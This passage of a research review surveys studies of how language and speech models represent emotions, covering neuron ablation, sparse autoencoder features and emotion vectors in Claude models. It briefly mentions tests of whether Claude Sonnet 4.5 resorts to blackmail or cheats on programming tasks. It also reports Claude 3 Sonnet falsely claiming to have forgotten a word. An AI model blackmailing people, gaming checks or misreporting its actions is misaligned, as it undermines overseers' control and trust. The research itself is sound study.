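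| Rule | A | B | C | Ranks first for anger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.01 | A |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 1.61 | 1.59 | 0 | C |
| Mean difference | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.02 | A |
| Contrast | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | B |

Frequency ranks A first for anger but gives it the same 0.90 for the other four emotions, so it doesn't show a link between A and anger. Entropy gives A the worst possible score because its five shares are equal. Only the mean difference reflects A's response to angry clips, which is four times as strong as its response to the others.

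The contrast rule misses A completely because it compares how often a neuron fires, not how strongly. The formulas here follow an earlier version of the paper. If the mean difference were calculated from P instead of M, it would also be zero for A, and none of the four rules would find A.

### Switching the neurons off

For each rule and emotion, Zhao and colleagues selected the top 0.5% of neurons and set their gates to zero. They then measured how accuracy changed on clips of that emotion and on clips of the other four. The table gives the change for the chosen emotion first, then the change for the others, both in percentage points and averaged over the emotions and the three collections.

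| Rule | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Mean difference | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Contrast | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |
| Random neurons | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Removing neurons chosen by mean difference or contrast hurts recognition of the emotion they were chosen for much more than recognition of other emotions. Comparing sets chosen for different emotions is a better test than the usual comparison with random neurons, because the sets are all picked by the same rule. If removing a set simply damaged the model, removing the sadness neurons would hurt recognition of anger as well, just as removing the anger neurons does.

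The other two rules fail in different ways. Selecting by frequency picks neurons that fire on nearly everything, so the sets for different emotions probably overlap heavily, and removing any one set from Audio Flamingo 3 ruins recognition of every emotion. Selecting by entropy favours rarely active neurons like C, which is a reason to be cautious about the text-only searches that relied on it, including those that removed "emotion neurons" and saw no harm.

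Contrast ignores how strongly a neuron fires and works about as well as mean difference, so accounting for strength is probably not what makes a rule successful. Both rules select neurons with a large absolute difference between emotions, which a neuron can only have if it fires fairly often for at least one emotion.

As in Lee and colleagues' experiments, some of the effect may come from a change in how readily the model gives a particular answer. Suppose a model answers "anger" for 60 of every 100 angry clips and 10 of every 100 others. If switching off the neurons makes it less likely to give that answer, the numbers might fall to 46 and 4. Accuracy on anger would drop by 14 points, and accuracy on the other emotions would rise slightly because the model would correctly label some clips it had mistaken for angry. The contrast row shows a similar pattern, which could occur even if the model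 distinguishes angry voices as well as before.

Switching off neurons found in one collection also tended to impair recognition of the matching emotion most when the model was tested on another collection. This held in all six combinations, although the effect was uneven and was weakest for "neutral". That makes sense if a model labels a clip neutral mainly when it detects no other emotion. The selected neurons were concentrated in the first layer, around layers 6 to 8, and around layers 19 to 22 of 28, with few in between.

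### Turning them up, with and without a chosen emotion

Zhao and colleagues also multiplied the gates of the selected neurons by a factor slightly above one. Amplifying the neurons for an emotion raised accuracy on clips of that emotion by 1.9 to 3.4 points under the two better rules, and lowered it on clips of other emotions by less than one point. These gains are small compared with the losses from switching the neurons off. They also depend on knowing the right answer, since the anger neurons are amplified on clips already known to be angry. The test therefore shows that the neurons push the model towards an answer, but not that amplifying them could help it recognize emotions in unlabelled clips.

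To find out whether they could, the researchers tried three methods that don't use the clip's label:

- **Two passes.** The model answers once, and then answers again with the neurons for its first answer amplified.
- **Mixture.** Every emotion's neurons are amplified, but those that are already more active get a larger boost.
- **Union.** All the selected neurons get the same boost.

None of these methods helped consistently. The largest gain for Qwen2.5-Omni was 0.9 points, from the mixture, and the largest for Audio Flamingo 3 was 1.0, from the union. All three methods lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy, by between 0.1 and 3.2 points. Zhao and colleagues suspect that neurons for different emotions interfere with one another when amplified together. The two-pass method also strengthens the model's first answer even when that answer is wrong.

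### Emotion labels in the training data

The study examines what these models contain, not how they learned it. But Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 can't count as networks never trained on emotion labels.

Kimi-Audio's second stage of training included five collections of speech labelled for emotion recognition, among them IEMOCAP and MELD. They make up only about 51 of the roughly 300,000 hours of recordings listed for that stage, but they may matter a great deal because Zhao and colleagues later tested the model on emotion recognition.

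*Audio Flamingo 3* (2025) lists MELD, MSP-Podcast and several smaller emotional speech collections in the model's training data. Labels also entered indirectly when its developers created questions about long conversations. They gave another language model transcripts with an emotion tag on each line and asked it for questions about why a speaker's mood had changed.

It is unclear whether Qwen2.5-Omni was trained on speech labelled for emotion. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives the model a score of 0.570 for emotion recognition on MELD, slightly above its predecessor's 0.553, but a model could reach such a score with or without labelled speech.

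If the neurons had merely memorised labelled recordings, switching them off should do little harm on collections missing from the model's training list. Under the contrast rule, the drops on those collections are nearly as large as on the others:

| Test collection | In Kimi-Audio's list? | Change for chosen emotion | In Audio Flamingo 3's list? | Change for chosen emotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
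| IEMOCAP | Yes | −13.0 | No | −13.7 |
| MELD | Yes | −10.7 | Yes | −15.7 |
| MSP-Podcast | No | −11.2 | Yes | −14.5 |

The second "No" is doubtful because one of Audio Flamingo 3's training examples is about an increasingly angry man whose bag has been lost, a scene that IEMOCAP's actors also improvised. Even if both "No" entries are right, the table is evidence only against memorisation, because a model that learned from labels what anger sounds like could also recognise it in new recordings.

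The neurons may still have existed before the model was trained on emotion labels. Kimi-Audio began as a text model, then trained on about 13 million hours of audio, and then on the labelled collections. Repeating the search on a copy saved just before that last stage would nearly settle the question, although the original text model may have learned from labelled text.

### Tone of voice, spoken words or the answer

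A person who shouts "Get out of my house!" expresses anger through both voice and words. A neuron that responds only to the words would be a text emotion neuron, even though the model's input is audio. Kimi-Audio receives both the voice and the words, and in natural recordings they usually agree. Zhao and colleagues don't report an experiment that separates them. The transfer between collections doesn't separate them either, because angry people in sitcoms and podcasts both sound angry and use angry words.

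Two experiments could separate them. One is to give the same model the transcript as text and check whether the same neurons respond. The other is to use recordings in which actors speak the same sentence in several emotions, so that only the voice varies. Collections such as RAVDESS do this, but Kimi-Audio was trained on RAVDESS, so a new collection would be better.

A third possibility is that the neurons represent the model's choice of answer. Shuffling the options rules out neurons that represent a particular option number, but the model still has to choose a category before it can find the matching number. Because Zhao and colleagues chose neurons using only correctly classified clips, the model was about to choose anger for every "angry" clip in the search. A neuron that represents "the answer is anger" would pass every rule, and switching it off would specifically lower accuracy on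 angry clips.

Misclassified clips would show whether a neuron detects emotion in the voice or represents the model's answer. If a model labels an angry clip "neutral", a neuron that detects anger in the voice should still respond, but one that represents the answer "angry" should not. Measuring activations during the recording separately from those just before the answer, instead of averaging over all positions, would also help. The selected neurons in the first layer are the best candidates for detecting something in the sound, since that layer works on input the model has barely processed. Those around layers 19 to 22 could just as easily be involved in choosing the answer.

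## Emotion features found by sparse autoencoders

In most of the neuron searches described so far, researchers first sort texts or recordings by emotion, then look for neurons that respond differently to each group. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features from unsorted activations, and researchers check afterwards whether any of them concern emotion. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, so the method can also find a representation of an emotion that is spread over many neurons.

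### Rebuilding activations from a few features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They recorded the neurons' activations at 8 billion points in ordinary text, then trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features to rebuild these lists of numbers. In slightly simplified form, the autoencoder turns a list x into feature activations fᵢ, and turns those into a rebuilt list x̂:

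fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

The weights eᵢ and the constant bᵢ determine when feature i is active, dᵢ is its direction, scaled to length 1, and c is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty like the one in the sentiment study, but it applies to activations instead of a probe's weights.

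When an autoencoder has more features than the layer has numbers, many combinations of features can rebuild those numbers, and the penalty is smallest for the combination with the lowest total activation. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which are 3 and 4 whenever a text describes grief. Features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild them with activations of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs an activation of only 5. If texts about grief are common enough, training will tend to produce that feature.

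The training loss has no term for emotion, and the same process produces features for semicolons and for Belgium. People decide which features relate to emotion when they select and name them, usually from top-activating examples or with the help of another language model. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, lists one from GPT-2 Small with two automatic descriptions: "words related to emotions", generated by GPT-3.5, and "references to emotion and emotional experiences", generated by GPT-4o-mini. The first describes a cue unit and the second something closer to a concept, so we can't tell from the descriptions alone what the feature encodes.

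### Sadness and inner conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model of the time. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals, so the features may miss some emotional information.

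Nobody can read through millions of features, so the researchers used short prompts to find relevant ones. One prompt was: John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels. They wanted to know which features made "sad" a more likely next word than "happy", and estimated this for each feature as

attribution = f × (d · g)

For each number in the stream, g gives how much the lead of "sad" over "happy" would grow if that number rose slightly. Schwettmann and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to trace the word "horse" to neurons. Templeton and colleagues checked their estimates by setting each active feature to zero. The estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.8.

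Two features had the largest effects. One responds to people who want to be alone and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness, crying and grief and was active on "John feels". Ranking features by activity would have been less helpful. Excluding features that respond to the start of any text, the three most active included one for "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and one for the word "alone", but not the sadness feature.

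The sadness feature was active although the prompt doesn't name sadness, so it does more than detect the word. Of the four kinds of unit, it could be the kind that represents sadness in general or the kind that represents the state of the person described. But this is only one prompt, and the comparison with "happy" doesn't show whether the feature promotes "sad" more than other unpleasant answers such as "angry".

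The steering experiments in the main text used other features. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although its architecture makes this impossible. When they held a feature for inner conflict at twice its highest recorded activation just before the reply, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Steering with this feature affected more than tone, but the feature covers dilemmas generally, and the features with the most similar directions concern trade-offs and legal disputes as well as guilt and reluctance. Steering with a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

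When researchers held a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its highest recorded activation, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The researchers found this unnerving, partly because it suggested an internal conflict. The result is weak evidence of what the feature normally does, since its activation never came near that level in the text they recorded it on.

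Templeton and colleagues also recorded which features were most active when someone asked Claude questions such as "How do you feel?" These included a feature for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it and one for statements that machines lack emotions. They warn against reading much into this, because a model may use features about emotion to explain that it has none.

### Twelve emotions in Gemma 3 1B

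*LLM Emotions*, a small independent project from 2026, tested whether features learned without labels would form separate groups for different emotions, and whether the network's representations of emotions would match the psychological map of valence and arousal. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, wrote two stories for each of 12 emotions and was told not to use the emotion word or a direct synonym.

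The author trained an autoencoder with 2,304 features on activations from layer 13 of 26. For each token, it keeps the 32 largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, instead of using an L1 penalty. The 24 stories provided only 14,252 tokens, about six per feature, and training went through them 400 times. Features learned from so little text may describe these particular stories more than anything general about the model.

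The autoencoder's loss used no emotion labels, but the steps before and after training did. The training text consisted entirely of stories requested by emotion, and the author used the same emotion words to group the activations and select features.

The main claim, that each emotion has its own "perfectly disjoint" features, is based on a comparison that always gives the same result. For each pair of emotions, the analysis kept only the features that were active for one and never for the other, then calculated how similar the two sets of activations were. The similarity was exactly 0 for all 66 pairs because two lists with no active feature in common always have a similarity of 0. Comparing two stories about happiness in this way would also give 0.

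Before this filtering, similarities between emotions ranged from 0.95 to 0.99, and a pair could share more than 1,700 of the 2,304 features. Selecting the features using some stories and checking them on others would be a test that could fail. With two stories per emotion, a "sadness feature" might respond to a place that happens to appear only in the sad stories.

The comparison with the psychological map uses the 12 emotions' average activations in the residual stream, so it doesn't test the autoencoder. Sun and colleagues did much the same with 27 emotions in Llama. The first axis accounted for 36.0% of the variation between emotions and separated all the pleasant ones from all the unpleasant ones. This is reasonable evidence that the axis represents valence, though it comes from a few stories.

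The second axis accounted for 19.3%. The author identifies it as arousal because it separates excited (92.1) from calm (−12.0). But angry (−2.6) falls slightly below happy (2.5), and anger is normally a high-arousal emotion. The author also chose the 12 emotions to cover the psychological map evenly, which makes the map's two axes easier to recover. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, a company's own study of 171 emotions in a larger Gemma model, again found valence on the first axis, but the second axis separated out hostile attitudes such as "vindictive" and "stubborn".

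*LLM Emotions* also reports steering valence and arousal independently, again using these axes rather than the features. Its numbers don't support independence. Without steering, the activations had a similarity of 0.08 with the valence axis. Pushing valence up raised this to 0.11, while pushing arousal up raised it to 0.22.

Removing half of the valence component should have moved the similarity towards 0, but instead raised it to 0.73. The author attributes this to a hidden negative tone in the neutral prompt, but that doesn't fit the starting similarity, which was slightly positive. A problem with the procedure seems more likely.

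Other researchers could repeat the search with better features. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B* page lists autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in December 2025, including one for layer 13 with about 16,000 features.

### Why models confuse disgust with anger

The best evidence on emotion features comes from a much larger study, *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026). Shu, Singh and ElSherief used publicly available autoencoders for every layer of seven Gemma and Llama models. They asked the models which of six emotions each of 9,870 texts implied. Each text was labelled with the emotion its writer reported.

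Labels played a large part in choosing the features:

1. For each emotion, the researchers kept features that were active on at least 1% of all texts and were in the top 10% by average activation on texts with that label.
2. They set each remaining feature to zero and measured how much the model's scores for the six emotion words changed.
3. They calculated the entropy of these six effects and kept the features with low entropy, meaning those that mainly affected one or a few emotions.
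4. They ranked these features by effect, switched off the top ones together, and stopped adding more when the combined effect levelled off.

This rule excludes very rare features and selects from the rest based on their effect on the output, unlike the entropy rule that Lee and colleagues used for neurons.

The researchers ended up with an average of 251 features per model, or 3.3 per layer for each emotion. Fear had the fewest features, and they had the strongest effects. Disgust had many weak ones, which overlapped most with the features for anger. On average, 12% of the features in either set were in both. The two sets also tended to be active on the same texts, with a correlation of 0.48.

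The overlap appears to affect the models' answers. When the researchers copied the activations of disgust features from texts expressing disgust into the processing of other texts, the models often changed their answer to "anger" instead of "disgust". Multiplying the disgust features' activations by two or more improved recognition of disgust, raising the average F1 score from about 0.4 to 0.6. Doing the same with the surprise features made the models worse at recognising nearly every emotion. Shu and colleagues point out that some texts expressing disgust may also express anger, so the overlap may be partly correct.

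In some models, disgust had separate features for revulsion at contamination and disapproval of people's conduct, and joy had separate features for enjoying company and achieving something. A search for a single disgust neuron would have missed this distinction.

In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the selected features in an early layer changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers, compared with about 80% in the last layers. Like the late neurons in speech models, these features may represent the answer the model is about to give. This is hard to rule out because the researchers recorded activations only at the last token before the answer. Features that are active mid-passage, before any question about emotion, would be better evidence of emotion representations. The main text also doesn't report the effect of switching off the same number of random, equally active features.

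*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* also reports that emotion features found by autoencoders can steer a model's emotional expression, and *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) uses such features at one layer to control the emotion expressed in a model's behaviour. Both treat a group of features as the unit that represents an emotion, so successful steering with a group doesn't show that any one feature represents joy, for example.

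### Features from networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether finding features with clear descriptions in a network shows that the network learned those concepts. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

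The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a Llama model describe them. They then showed the model passages with marked tokens and asked it to judge, from each description, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In many settings the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave every token a new random list of numbers each time it occurred.

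That last result suggests that a feature can match a word even when the network hasn't learned what the word means. A random network still turns the word "grief" into roughly the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for those numbers, and "the word grief" will describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated a feature. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random networks they mostly responded to one or a few.

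The objection is strongest against studies that count emotion features or score their descriptions. It applies less to Shu and colleagues' study, because changing a feature in a random network wouldn't improve its recognition of disgust. As a control, researchers can randomise the same model, train the same kind of autoencoder on it and repeat the whole search for emotion features. The test texts should convey emotion without emotion words, as the stories in *LLM Emotions* did, so that a feature that only responds to a single word can't pass the test.

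### One feature for sadness, or eleven

The number of features an autoencoder has also affects what it finds. Of the autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the medium one had two and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting*. Templeton and colleagues don't trace a split for sadness, but nothing suggests that emotion features don't split, and a larger autoencoder might have separate features for bereavement, homesickness and crying.

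This complicates ablation. Suppose a small autoencoder has one sadness feature, and switching it off changes the network's answer on 100 sad texts. If a larger autoencoder splits that feature into five, switching off any one of them might change only 20 answers. Someone could conclude that sadness matters less, even though the network is the same. Autoencoder size could therefore partly explain the finding that disgust relies on many weak features. Shu and colleagues used autoencoders with about 16,000 features for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama. They saw similar trends at both sizes, but they used each size on a different model, and they say wider autoencoders might reveal finer concepts.

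An autoencoder that is too small can miss concepts that the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even with the largest autoencoder. Common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. A missing feature for homesickness would therefore be weak evidence that the model can't represent it.

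The split features have similar directions and meanings to the original feature, so they may describe the same thing in more detail, like the more specific car neurons that Cammarata found in larger image networks. But researchers still need to check any claim about how many features an emotion has, or how strong they are, across several autoencoder sizes in the same model. They can also group features with similar directions and switch off the whole group. If splitting is the only difference between sizes, this should have roughly the same effect at every size.

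### Features compared with simple directions

Researchers with labelled texts can also get emotion directions without training an autoencoder, by taking averages as several of the earlier studies did. Shu and colleagues compared this approach, which they call emotion-vector steering, with multiplying each of their selected features by a number chosen in training. The scores below are F1 averaged over the six emotions. EmoEvent is a separate dataset that they didn't use to choose the multipliers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

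| Model | Main dataset: vector / features | EmoEvent: vector / features | Perplexity: unsteered / vector / features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 17.5 / 17.8 / 17.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.46 | 13.3 / 13.7 / 13.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B-PT | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.37 | 14.8 / 19.5 / 14.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 34.3 / 61.5 / 32.9 |
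| Gemma-3-12B-PT | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 11.2 / 16.5 / 11.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 18.4 / 21.9 / 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.42 | 11.5 / 11.5 / 11.5 |

Features did better on the main dataset in every model, but the simple vectors did better on EmoEvent in five of the seven. This could mean that the multipliers were partly overfitted to the main dataset. Some of the improvement does carry over, since steering with features raised the average score on XED, another separate dataset, from 0.43 to 0.49. The vectors also damaged ordinary prediction in several models, while the features hardly affected it.

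The researchers also removed texts containing words or phrases closely tied to a label and balanced the six emotions. Feature steering still raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.65, so those words and phrases can't account for the whole gain.

Templeton and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They couldn't interpret any of the simple directions they made for comparison, and most didn't steer the model as expected. But they made these directions from only the few prompts they had used to find the matching features, and they acknowledge that the result may not apply to directions made from more data. The 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, were made from more data.

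To test whether features are better units for steering than a single direction, researchers would need to give both methods the same labelled examples and the same amount of tuning. They could train a single direction with the objective Shu and colleagues used for their multipliers. They could also train multipliers for 251 equally active features unrelated to emotion. If those improved recognition just as much, the gain would come from the training and not from the emotion features.

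## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also directions made from averages, but Sofroniew and colleagues calculated them from 205,200 short stories instead of a few prompts. They work at Anthropic, so they could read and change the activations of a commercial model that outsiders can only query. They used the vectors to test the model's preferences and behavior, including whether it resorts to blackmail or cheats on programming tasks.

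### From stories to vectors

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. For each combination of word and topic, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting.

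The researchers ran the stories back through Claude and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If aₛ is this average for story s, three steps give the vector vₑ for emotion e:

mₑ = average of aₛ over the 1,200 stories about emotion e

uₑ = mₑ − average of m over all 171 emotions

vₑ = uₑ − Σₖ (uₑ · pₖ) pₖ

The second step removes what the stories for all the emotions have in common. The third removes variation unrelated to emotion. To find that variation, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and took the main axes pₖ along which the activations differ, using enough axes to cover half of the variation.

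Suppose the stream held only three numbers, averaging 4, 2 and 3 over the stories about desperation and 1, 2 and 1 over all the emotions. Subtracting the second set of averages from the first gives (3, 0, 2). If neutral dialogues vary only in the third number, perhaps because it reflects how formal a text is, the last step sets that number to zero and leaves (3, 0, 0).

Each unit is a direction in the residual stream, not a single neuron. Because the search starts from a list of emotion names, it returns a vector for every name, even if the model makes little use of the distinction. Sofroniew and colleagues note that similar methods could extract many other concepts, including hunger and physical soreness. They consider the emotion vectors notable because of how the model uses them.

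Every emotion has stories about the same 100 topics, so topic details such as fences and lost jobs should cancel out, but Claude's writing habits may not. In the published examples, characters wipe their hands on their jeans in stories about desperation, nervousness and guilt. If that gesture is more common for some emotions than for others, averaging won't remove it, and the vectors for these three emotions will be more similar than they should be.

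The stories seem to depict the intended emotions. The researchers inspected ten stories for each of 30 emotions. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had the same Claude model write new stories to the same design and coded 300 of them. All but two clearly showed the intended emotion, and none used its name, though one person did all the coding.

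### Responses to new text

The researchers measured each vector's activation across a large collection of documents and chats, and found that it was highest on passages that illustrated the matching emotion. They also used the model's output layer to find which words each vector makes more likely. The "desperate" vector raised the probability of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised that of "grief" and "tears".

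Hollowell examined top-activating passages more closely in Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on a token that expresses no concept of its own. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors therefore do more than detect words. The token where a vector peaks often gives little idea of what the vector represents, and the surrounding passage is more informative.

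A more demanding test used 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the writer has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. In another, someone is breaking into the writer's apartment and the phone is almost dead. The vectors for the implied emotions were generally highly active just before Claude's reply. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, which the researchers link to Claude's tendency to respond empathetically. Activity at that point may therefore reflect the coming reply as well as the user's situation.

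A third test resembled the Tylenol comparison described earlier. As the dose in a message about back pain rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. But the reading from a vector for danger would also rise, because an overdose is dangerous whether or not anyone is afraid. The "afraid" vector probably covers more than physical danger, because some of the stories used to derive it are about things like an invitation to a video call.

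The vectors could also have captured events from the stories. To check, the researchers added each of 12 vectors to the residual stream while asking Claude what had just happened. Claude didn't invent story details such as fences or eviction notices, and it still recognised that the conversation had only begun. Its tone changed in some cases.

### The main axes of difference

Vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions. When the researchers had an algorithm sort the vectors into ten groups, one contained joy and excitement, and another contained anger and hostility. Other groups contained less similar emotions. The largest, with 41 words, included "terrified", "amazed" and "disgusted".

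The axis along which the vectors differ most accounts for 26% of their variation and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second axis accounts for 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Both correlations are calculated over the 45 emotions that also appear in an earlier study of human ratings.

Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and expect much simpler models of word meaning to show a similar structure. Hollowell's results support this. In Gemma, the correlation with valence was already 0.48 in the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The correlation with arousal was only 0.18 there and rose to 0.67 about two-thirds of the way through the network. A valence axis alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has inferred anyone's emotion.

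*Emotions Where Art Thou*, by Reichman, Avsian and Heck, reports a different set of axes in Llama-3.1-8B. They took neutral sentences and versions rewritten to express various emotions, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for the main axes along which these averages differed. The first again resembled valence. They interpreted the second as dominance, or how much control a person has, the third as the urge to approach or avoid something, and the fourth as arousal.

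The two models may differ less than this suggests. Reichman and colleagues named each axis from the order of a small set of emotions along it, and they call the match with psychological theory a surface-level resemblance. With so few emotions, several names can fit the same axis. The first and second axes both have happiness and surprise at one end and fear at the other, so "control" is hard to distinguish from pleasantness.

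Reichman and colleagues also tested how well single neurons distinguish one emotion from others. A neuron passed if a random text expressing the emotion had more than a 90% chance of activating it more strongly than a random text expressing a different emotion. For the six basic emotions, an average of 75% of the neurons in each layer passed, ranging from 48% for fear to 98% for sadness. The researchers conclude that emotion is spread throughout the network.

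The high percentages of neurons that pass the test for sadness could arise if the sad sentences were longer than the others. The test uses each neuron's highest activation anywhere in a text, so a longer text gives every neuron, even one unrelated to sadness, more chances to reach a high value. Repeating the test on sentences of equal length would show whether this matters. If nearly every neuron still responded to sadness, there would be little point in looking for a single sadness neuron.

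### The same method on open models

Hollowell tested the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) applied a smaller version of the method to two assistant models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200, and tested each model on stories written by both models.

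| Model tested | Author of the stories | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

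The last four rows report the best result from any layer, which gives them a slight advantage over Hollowell's results, for which the layer was fixed in advance. Even so, valence appears in every model. How clearly arousal appears depends heavily on which model wrote the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories may vary more in intensity and physical signs of excitement. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated because the figure, though close to Claude's, held only for the full list of 171 emotions and only in late layers.

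The models also differ in which layers represent valence. In Apertus-8B, the correlation is near zero in the first half of the network and then rises sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaks early and then collapses. A researcher who copied Anthropic's choice of a layer two-thirds of the way through could therefore miss valence in a model that represents it well in other layers.

These replications help test whether emotion vectors can arise without emotion labels. Apertus is especially useful because its training data is public, so outsiders can check it for labelled emotion datasets, which they can't do for Claude. Hollowell's result shows that the valence structure doesn't depend on training a model to be an assistant.

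Sofroniew and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by applying the same vectors to Claude before and after its assistant training. The readings just before a reply correlated at 0.83 between the two versions on neutral questions and at 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Training raised the readings for "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" and lowered those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The comparison assumes that each vector kept its meaning during training.

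Hollowell and van der Ben et al. both replicated the arrangement of the vectors, but neither steered their models, so they didn't test the claim that the vectors affect behaviour.

### An emotion at each token, not a lasting mood

The vectors represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the current text and to what comes next, so a reading on the "desperate" vector doesn't necessarily mean that Claude is representing *itself* as desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that when Claude writes a story for a user, the vectors track the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end.

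Emotion vector readings can change within a single token. The researchers chose eight conversations in which the user's message, such as one about having just been fired, would probably call for a reply with a different emotional tone. Readings at the full stop ending the user's message correlated at 0.59 with the average readings during Claude's reply, while readings at the colon introducing the reply correlated at 0.87. The model seems to have prepared the emotional tone of its reply by the colon.

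The researchers also had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, whose emotions they specified separately. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, at almost right angles to the first, for the other participant's emotion. The first set was nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and it changed little when the researchers replaced the two with "Person 1" and "Person 2". So they found no set of vectors specific to Claude.

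The probe for a lasting emotional state, described earlier, failed on ordinary documents, but such a state could still exist in a form that the paper's methods miss. Claude may also not need one, because attention can look up earlier parts of the conversation at any token. A person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas Claude could reply just as consistently by retrieving the bad news each time it becomes relevant.

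### Choosing between activities

To test preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, from proofreading to helping with a terrorist attack. They asked Claude to choose between every pair, in both orders, and recorded whether it gave a higher score to "A" or "B" as the next token. They then converted the 4,032 results into Elo ratings, a system known from chess. In its standard form, the probability that activity A beats activity B is

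P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings. Equal ratings give each activity a 50% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives the higher-rated one a 91% chance. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2,465, formatting data into tables was rated 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people was rated 583.

The researchers then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors on the words describing the activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" reading had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo rating, and the "hostile" reading had a correlation of −0.74. There were exceptions, such as doing boring work, which had one of the higher "blissful" readings but an Elo rating of only 1,159.

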